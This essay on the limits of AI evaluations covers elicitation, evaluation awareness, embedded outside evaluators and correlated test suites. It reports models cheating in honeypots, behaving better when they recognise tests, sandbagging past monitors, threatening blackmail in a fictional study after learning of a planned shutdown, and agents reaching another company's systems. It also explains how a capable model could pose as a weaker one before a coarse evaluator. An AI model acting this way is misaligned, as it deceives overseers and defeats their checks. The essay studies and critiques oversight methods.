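A failed attempt to bring out an ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a 90% chance that her tests would reveal the ability if the model had it. If the tests find nothing, the chance that it does falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If her tests had only a 30% chance of revealing the ability, the chance would fall only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%.

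The evaluator has no good way to choose between 90% and 30%. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, has pointed out that evaluators have no principled measure of how hard they tried. They can easily count hours and money, but these don't show how close they came to the best possible method.

Testers can partly address this by recording how the results change with effort. If the best success rate is 2% after one day, 6% after ten and 7% after a hundred, it seems to be levelling off, which is more reassuring than 2%, 6% and 18%. But GPT-4 Turbo's score rose because researchers gave it a different kind of harness, and testers might not have been able to predict that increase from the results of more days with the old one.

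Low scores also have causes that testers can correct for, such as a model refusing a dangerous question that it could answer. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes so that the score would err on the high side. This does not correct for low scores caused by weak prompts.

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, provides a more recent example of elicitation changing a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and put the same five to every model. *EvalDetectBench* instead used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

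The result was an AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The fixed questions had understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08. They worked about as well as the tailored ones with GPT-5.4, but nobody could have known beforehand which models they would suit.

The researchers treat their new scores as an upper bound on awareness, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the questions bring out everything the model can do and that the model answers honestly. The improvement over the fixed questions is a reason to doubt the first assumption, and the researchers say nobody has tested the second.

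### What a coarse evaluator can certify

Better prompts can't reveal a skill that the evaluator can't recognise. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, an October preprint, Mahran (2026) analyses this limit by asking which inputs each party can tell apart.

Suppose an evaluator sorts emails into four groups by topic: refunds, deliveries, complaints and everything else. It can't tell an urgent email from a routine one. In Mahran's *echo test*, the evaluator sends the model an email and accepts any reply that it would put in the same group. Four models might take the test:

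| What the model can tell apart | Number of groups | Result if it tries its best |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 4 | Passes |
| Topic and urgency | 8 | Passes |
| Topic, but it confuses deliveries with complaints | 3 | Fails |
| Topic and urgency, with the same confusion | 6 | Fails |

The first two models both pass, so a pass shows only that a model distinguishes at least the evaluator's four groups. It may distinguish many more. The last two fail because they cannot always tell a delivery email from a complaint. When they can't, they must give both the same reply, and the evaluator will accept that reply for at most one of them. The fourth model has more groups than the evaluator but still fails because it lacks one of the evaluator's distinctions.

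Mahran proves a *one-sided bound*, meaning that passing establishes a minimum for what a model can distinguish but no maximum. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. A model that misses one of those distinctions will fail the echo test once the evaluator tries both inputs that the model confuses.

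Harder questions don't raise that minimum, because the evaluator still grades the answers by topic alone. Only an evaluator that makes finer distinctions can raise it. If the firm's evaluator could also recognise urgency, a pass would show that the model can distinguish at least eight groups. The test would still set no upper limit on the model's ability, and it could not distinguish a model that hid its ability to recognise urgency from one that lacked it.

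Failing the echo test is therefore a poor sign that a model is hiding an ability. A tester who treats every failure as concealment will wrongly suspect the two honest models that confuse deliveries with complaints, and will clear a model that hides its ability to recognize urgency by behaving like the first model in the table.

The proof relies on several idealised assumptions. Each party either can or can't tell two inputs apart, with nothing in between. The same input always produces the same reply, regardless of earlier tests. The floor is certain only if the evaluator tries every input.

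Mahran also allows for models that can reply differently to the same input. Suppose a model confuses two inputs and answers at random, and let λ be the chance that its reply is acceptable for the first. The chance that its reply is acceptable for the second is at most 1 − λ, so the model gets both right with probability at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than 1/4. The chance of passing five independent rounds is at most 1/1,024.

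Telling inputs apart takes much less ability than doing something useful with them. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything, and most language models can copy text. Mahran accepts this and claims only that telling inputs apart is necessary for competence. The theorem also shows only that a capable model *could* imitate a weaker one. To do so, the model would have to know how its evaluator sees things and have a reason to hide its abilities.

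So the preprint adds to the advice to try harder rather than replacing it. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the benchmark could already detect successful exploits, and better elicitation produced more of them. A sharper evaluator matters when the grader can't detect the relevant difference, for example when a judge sees only a model's final answers and the tester wants to know about the model's reasoning.

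### Models that recognise tests

To imitate a weaker model only during tests, a model needs some way to recognise them, and current models are fairly good at that. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models and found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 for recognising tests. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

These scores depend partly on where the real conversations came from. Models from every family rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models, so the mix of conversations can change which model appears most aware. The scores also measure what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it thinks about being in a test while it works.

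Developers and outside testers have published several figures on unprompted awareness:

- In cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the author quotes a figure of 43% from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. This is the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.
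- Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast.
- Six OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts at one safety test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

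The three sets of figures use different definitions and different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They do show that awareness is common enough to affect results.

### Behaviour that depends on being sampled

A random sample supports conclusions about the rest of a population only if choosing an item doesn't change it. A health inspector who visits a restaurant on randomly chosen days learns little about the other days if the cooks recognise her and work more carefully while she is there.

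Suppose the assistant never fails when it recognises a test, and fails at rate q when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the upper bound on q after n clean tests has the same form as for a grader that misses a share of failures:

q ≈ 3 / (n(1 − a))

With 1,000 clean tests and a = 80%, q could be as high as 1.5%. If the assistant also mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use could be up to 1.35%, or 13,500 failures a day instead of the 3,000 that the ordinary bound allows. If it recognises every test, the clean run gives no upper bound. The calculation assumes that recognition is unrelated to a conversation's difficulty. If the assistant recognises mainly the tests it would otherwise fail, the true rate could be higher.

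More tests of the same kind can't reveal the problem, but tests that are harder to recognise would help. One advantage of replaying real conversations is that GPT-5.2 could hardly tell them from real use. This advantage is less certain when the model uses tools. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a model may notice inconsistencies in a simulated tool's responses.

Recognising a test can greatly change how a model behaves. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

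Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, even though it had cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a larger set of honeypots. That rate was a third of the next-best model's and had looked like a great improvement in honesty. The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and tested the added line in a single environment.

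Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. The OpenAI study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026 tested whether coding agents respected warnings. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real use. The models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed it correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

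Hsu and Arnesen concluded that models' beliefs about a test's purpose mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They matched tests to real cases only approximately, and the attempts in which models guessed wrong may also have been harder. Even so, a developer can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

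### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts, internal signals suggested the model was privately considering that it might be in a test. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal signals, 0.8% only in the text, and 0.3% in both. Reading only the text would have caught about one in seven of these turns. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

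Researchers can also suppress the internal signals and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real settings than it was in the tests. Or the thought "this could be a test" may help it recognise misuse, in which case suppressing the thought removes a safeguard that would also work in real use.

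Anthropic reported that awareness and reasoning about grading appeared to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. The post by cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of the effect. The 43% figure measures how often awareness influenced a choice, but to adjust the other results, readers also need to know whether the choices became safer and by how much.

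Measurements of a model's internals may also give only a lower bound on what it can distinguish. If a measuring tool gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but if the readings are the same, the model may still distinguish the inputs in a way the tool doesn't detect. Mahran shows that a tool can prove that a model doesn't distinguish two inputs only if the tool loses no information from the representation it reads.

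### Further training and other evaluators

Further training can reveal an ability that prompts do not. In experiments that Mahran reviews, researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model. Training them on a few good demonstrations then often restored the hidden ability. A few examples are unlikely to teach a whole skill, so a sudden improvement suggests that the model already had most of it.

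This works best when people can supply good examples of the skill. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write examples of a skill no human has, such as finding a kind of security flaw that experts haven't discovered.

Such methods matter more if models can underperform without anyone noticing. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform in adversarial tests, its monitors did not detect it. This is evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it tends to. OpenAI bases its concern largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI has added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

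Several evaluators together can detect differences that one alone would miss. In the email example, adding a second evaluator that recognises only urgency would split the four groups into eight. A second evaluator that also sorted by topic would add nothing, however carefully it worked. The firm should therefore choose evaluators whose skills and methods differ.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will assess the company from inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They may find weaknesses in those evaluations that more test scores would not reveal.

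### Tests that overstate a danger

Evaluators who work hard to bring out bad behaviour can also make it seem more typical than it is. In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AISI criticised tests of *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes their complaints that many of these tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence", lack hypotheses and control conditions, and lead to exaggerated interpretations. The researchers compared the field to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the idea of talking with apes, read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

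In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had closed off the harmless alternatives one by one until blackmail looked like the best option. The study shows that some models can resort to blackmail under extreme pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

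A control condition would help explain why a model blackmails someone in a test. Suppose the model blackmails a man in 60% of trials when he plans to shut it down, and in 55% when he has no such plan. Fear of shutdown would then be a poor explanation for most of the blackmail, and the researchers should check whether the model was following cues in the story. If the rate without the shutdown plan were 2%, fear of shutdown would be a much stronger explanation.

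The AISI researchers said that their criticisms did not apply to every study, and they wanted better research on scheming, not less. They had credited a 2024 study led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, agreed that researchers needed more training in experimental design, but argued that models change so fast that quick, less rigorous exploration is also necessary. Such exploration seems reasonable if researchers follow up a striking case with a controlled experiment before anyone treats it as evidence of a general tendency.

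Evaluation awareness complicates even a controlled experiment. A model may behave badly in an artificial story because it recognises that nobody will get hurt, and an equally artificial control story would not reveal this. The researchers would also need to vary how realistic the story is, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did with their audits.

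## How evaluation work has grown since 2022

In 2022, "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) reported that the average language model had results on fewer than one in five of its scenarios. Developers now test models throughout training, and governments and nonprofits test some of them before release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an outside team had begun working inside the company with much the same access as its employees. The team can run tests, question staff and examine how Anthropic trains its models. A claim about untested behaviour needs support from outside the tests, so evidence from staff and training could help show that an evaluation is complete, which more test questions could not do. How much it helps depends on what companies let evaluators see, what the evaluators may publish and who pays them.

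### Counting the growth

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Governments later began testing models too. The US AI Safety Institute published its first evaluation, done jointly with its British counterpart, in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the two institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software work before its release. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level.

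Early in 2025, the US institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company that would run them for any developer who volunteered. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities that were unlikely to keep up with demand. By September, OpenAI had voluntary agreements with the UK's AISI and with CAISI, which replaced the US institute, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

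Several outside groups may now test the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five organisations that had tested its models: the US and UK institutes, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR, a nonprofit that studies what models can do on their own. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as launch candidates. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's contributions to system cards up to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

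Published tests have multiplied too. Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for agents, all of which appeared between April 2023 and March 2026, an average of about one a month.

The number of runs is far larger. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. But 1,000 tasks tried 141 times each would give the same total, so the total is weak evidence of how much the evaluations cover.

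Evaluation work is also attracting money. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. A month later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Neither figure is a yearly budget, because donors may spread a commitment over several years and an expected investment may never happen.

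These counts measure different things and can't be combined into a growth rate. Not every developer reports safety testing, either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card mentioned no safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so a danger the company missed would be hard to address after release.

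### Testing inside the companies

The companies that build the models still do most of the testing themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the methods two of them use. OpenAI combines easily repeated automated evaluations with slower assessments by experts. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, and reports on harmful content separately from advanced capabilities. Both can test during training, when they can still change the model or its safeguards.

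Some of these teams draw on people elsewhere in the company. According to a summary on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, Victoria Westerhoff told an October 2024 workshop that the AI red team she leads at Microsoft works with other Microsoft teams and with outside experts on particular harms. It does so because people who understand a product well are better at seeing what could go wrong with it.

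Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds of outside work at the same event. Some outsiders look for new risks, and OpenAI turns what they find into new evaluations. Specialists assess a particular subject, and independent researchers improve the methods. The first kind adds risks to the company's list, while the second mostly assesses risks already on it.

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the workshop, objected that companies write their own tests and grade themselves, which she thought could bias the results and make them hard to apply elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, answers that internal teams know their systems best, and outside assessment can complement their work but can't replace it. Both points seem right. The staff who know a system best are also likely to share assumptions about how people will use it.

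In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, according to OpenAI. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that no single research team could explore the full space of useful evaluation ideas. The exchange partly addressed this limit by giving each company a second team with different habits, but it covered only models already public, so it could not have delayed their release.

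### Why companies test so much more

Company safety policies are one reason evaluation work has grown. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the release of its models to their test results, and other developers followed. As Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains, evaluations under such a policy determine a model's level of risk, and the company promises not to release the model until its safeguards match that level. A company whose policy covers four kinds of risk, with two thresholds for each, needs evidence about eight thresholds for each major model.

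In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. It also had to rule out the need for the fourth level. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level, including its warning signs, before reaching the third, and had not fully done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, and it has since rewritten the policy again. By changing its own thresholds, a company can also change which tests it needs to run.

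New laws have added to the demand for evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

Models have become harder to test. A chatbot's answer to one question takes a few seconds to read, but an agent may work for hours with tools. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain that testers now have to examine the whole sequence of actions, because an agent may reach the right outcome by an unwanted shortcut. They note that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage credits to evaluate on one benchmark, ExploitBench, excluding the engineers' time.

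Agents also need testing at more than one level. Chen and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which software developers took longer to finish their work with AI tools, although people had expected the tools to speed them up. A test of the agent alone would not have predicted this. To learn how an agent affects a workplace, evaluators also have to study the people who work there, which requires another kind of evaluation.

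Tests become less useful as models learn to pass them, and their replacements have to be written by people with more expertise. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says that test makers once relied on undergraduates, then on doctoral students, and now on experts in each field. Models have begun to catch the experts' mistakes. Tools such as Petri and Bloom make tests easier to write, but they can't supply a correct answer that no available expert knows.

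### From finished models to development

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the last days before its release. AISI has set out a broader schedule, in which developers test again whenever the risk may have risen, such as when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when the developer connects a new tool, or when someone else publishes software that gets more out of existing models. Such software can make a model more capable in practice without changing its parameters.

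METR now reviews companies as well as models. In a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of their private information could appear in the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals that don't depend on model releases.

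Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Apollo gives three general reasons why such tests fall short:

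- A model may do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's narrower claim follows from the order of events, since nobody can test a final version before it exists. That doesn't show that evaluators have to work inside the company, because OpenAI could have sent unfinished versions to outside testers, as it did with o3. Apollo's point about procedures is a better argument for working inside, because a tester who has only the model can't find out which of the company's computers lack a monitor. But OpenAI's own employees had full access and did not prevent the incident, so an outside team with the same access might not have prevented it either. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, because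 it was preparing to do this kind of work itself.

Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated afterwards. They had six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator with full access to a company's records therefore still needs a reliable way to search them, because a poor search, like a poor grader, can miss problems and give a clean result.

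### Pledges and agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies as a first step towards controlling the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that his company would do the same, giving the evaluators "employee-like access". People now call these outsiders *embedded evaluators*.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included people from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the auditing institute AVERI, all signing in a personal capacity. They asked for at least the following:

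- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators. The evaluators should have no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on the findings.
- **Several evaluators.** They should cover different risks, and the companies should let them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove only certain protected information, within a time limit.
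- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of funding after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** It should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk work, and include frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

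OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive what each evaluation needs, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

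Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 days on site for the three people who investigated the July incident. They want to know whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors, and they will check four claims:

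1. Training gave models no incentive to do so.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring the behaviour out.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards it, somebody could detect the reasoning.

Only the second claim concerns test results in the usual sense. The others could supply the premises that test results lack. For example, evidence about what training rewarded could help two testers who disagree over whether a model is concealing an ability. That evidence would still be incomplete, because a model can pick up habits that nobody can see in the training data. But it could fail for different reasons than the tests do.

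METR's project could also yield an estimate of what OpenAI's tests miss. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have overlooked. If the two organisations compared the failures they found, they could use capture-recapture, as the email firm did with its outside testers. The estimate might well be too low, because both will work from many of the same records.

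In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider can. But it argues that an evaluator who works with several developers can build expertise in scheming that no single developer has much commercial reason to acquire. This requires many developers to take part. Apollo also warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

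Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and approved of OpenAI's choice of partners, but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from the stronger pledge. He hoped the pilots would lead to something broader. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

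### Access, payment and publication

The arrangements differ a good deal, even within one company.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | METR, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic, which must approve |
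| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from one training run | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models, documents and researchers | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions |

Critics of OpenAI's terms have focused on the limits on assessors' conversations with staff. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage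 an engineer who is worried about a project from speaking up.

Von Arx thinks employees matter because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. If a company chooses which employees its evaluators can meet, nobody can tell from the interviews what the others would have said. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covered what mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

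This dispute matters more for some claims than for others. To check whether training rewarded deception, Apollo mainly needs training data and records, some of which OpenAI has agreed to provide. To check that no model has tried to undermine its controls during internal use, Apollo first has to know everywhere staff use the models. Internal messages and chance conversations could reveal a use nobody had listed.

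Tomek Korbak was more severe, calling Altman's promise an overpromise that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the July incident, and OpenAI had dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety. Mother Jones adds that METR's project covers less than METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

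Anthropic's terms are broader but, on a strict reading, also fall short of what the open letter asks for. The signatories would exempt only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties from access, while Anthropic also withholds legally privileged material and its models' architecture.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model on them. Keeping the questions secret is harder when the evaluators work on the developer's own computers.

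Payment is most contentious in Accenture's case. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

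That business conflicts with the open letter's first condition, though the payment may not, because the signatories object only to fees that depend on the findings. Even without such fees, a company may be able to influence the findings, because the evaluator knows the company can decline to renew the contract.

METR takes no money from AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AISI. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Anthropic compares its scheme for outside evaluators to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI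 select their evaluators and agree to the terms voluntarily.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first negotiated for significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic now says that it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

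Under another rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a week without a monitor or a minor technical detail.

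An evaluator who has seen the hidden material can help with that. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after reading the unredacted version. METR assessed what kinds of information Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing them.

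## Whether more suites mean more coverage

A large AI company may now run its own evaluations, several published benchmarks and an automated audit, and then give the model to outside testers. So many suites could catch nearly everything between them if they missed failures independently of one another. For example, if ten such suites each catch half of all failure types, the chance that a given type escapes all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, so together they miss about 0.1% of the types.

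Now suppose that 20% of the types are on nobody's list. The ten suites miss all of these, and an eleventh written from the same lists would too. Each suite could still catch half of all types, so the suites' individual catch rates wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the results. The calculations behind this method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that is true.

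Let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the chance would be the first term alone. That happens only when the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally likely to make a program fail. If some inputs are harder than others, programs written separately will still tend to fail on the same ones.

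The same calculation works for test suites if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen suite misses a given type of failure. Suppose that 10% of suites miss each of the easier types and 90% miss each of the harder ones, with equal numbers of both. An average suite catches half of all types. Ten suites together miss about 35% of the harder types (0.9¹⁰) and almost none of the easier ones, which is about 17% of all types. They would miss only 0.1% if each suite had a 50% chance of missing every type. Twenty suites would still miss 6%.

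Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

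About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer works with limited precision. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so recruiting in two places didn't prevent them.

The experiment used one small problem and measured programs rather than tests, so the size of the effect may be quite different for AI evaluations. The reason for it probably still applies, because people who write evaluations read the same papers, worry about the same incidents, and increasingly use the same few models to write their tests. None of the 40 agent benchmarks surveyed by Li, Fung and colleagues was mainly about unreliable behaviour.

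Test suites do have one advantage over programs that vote, because a single suite can expose a failure on its own, while several faulty programs can outvote a correct one. Adding a suite therefore can't reduce coverage, although it may add very little.

### Scores that move together

One way to look for overlap between suites is to check whether they rank models in the same order. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes many leaderboards as based on the naive assumption that each benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others.

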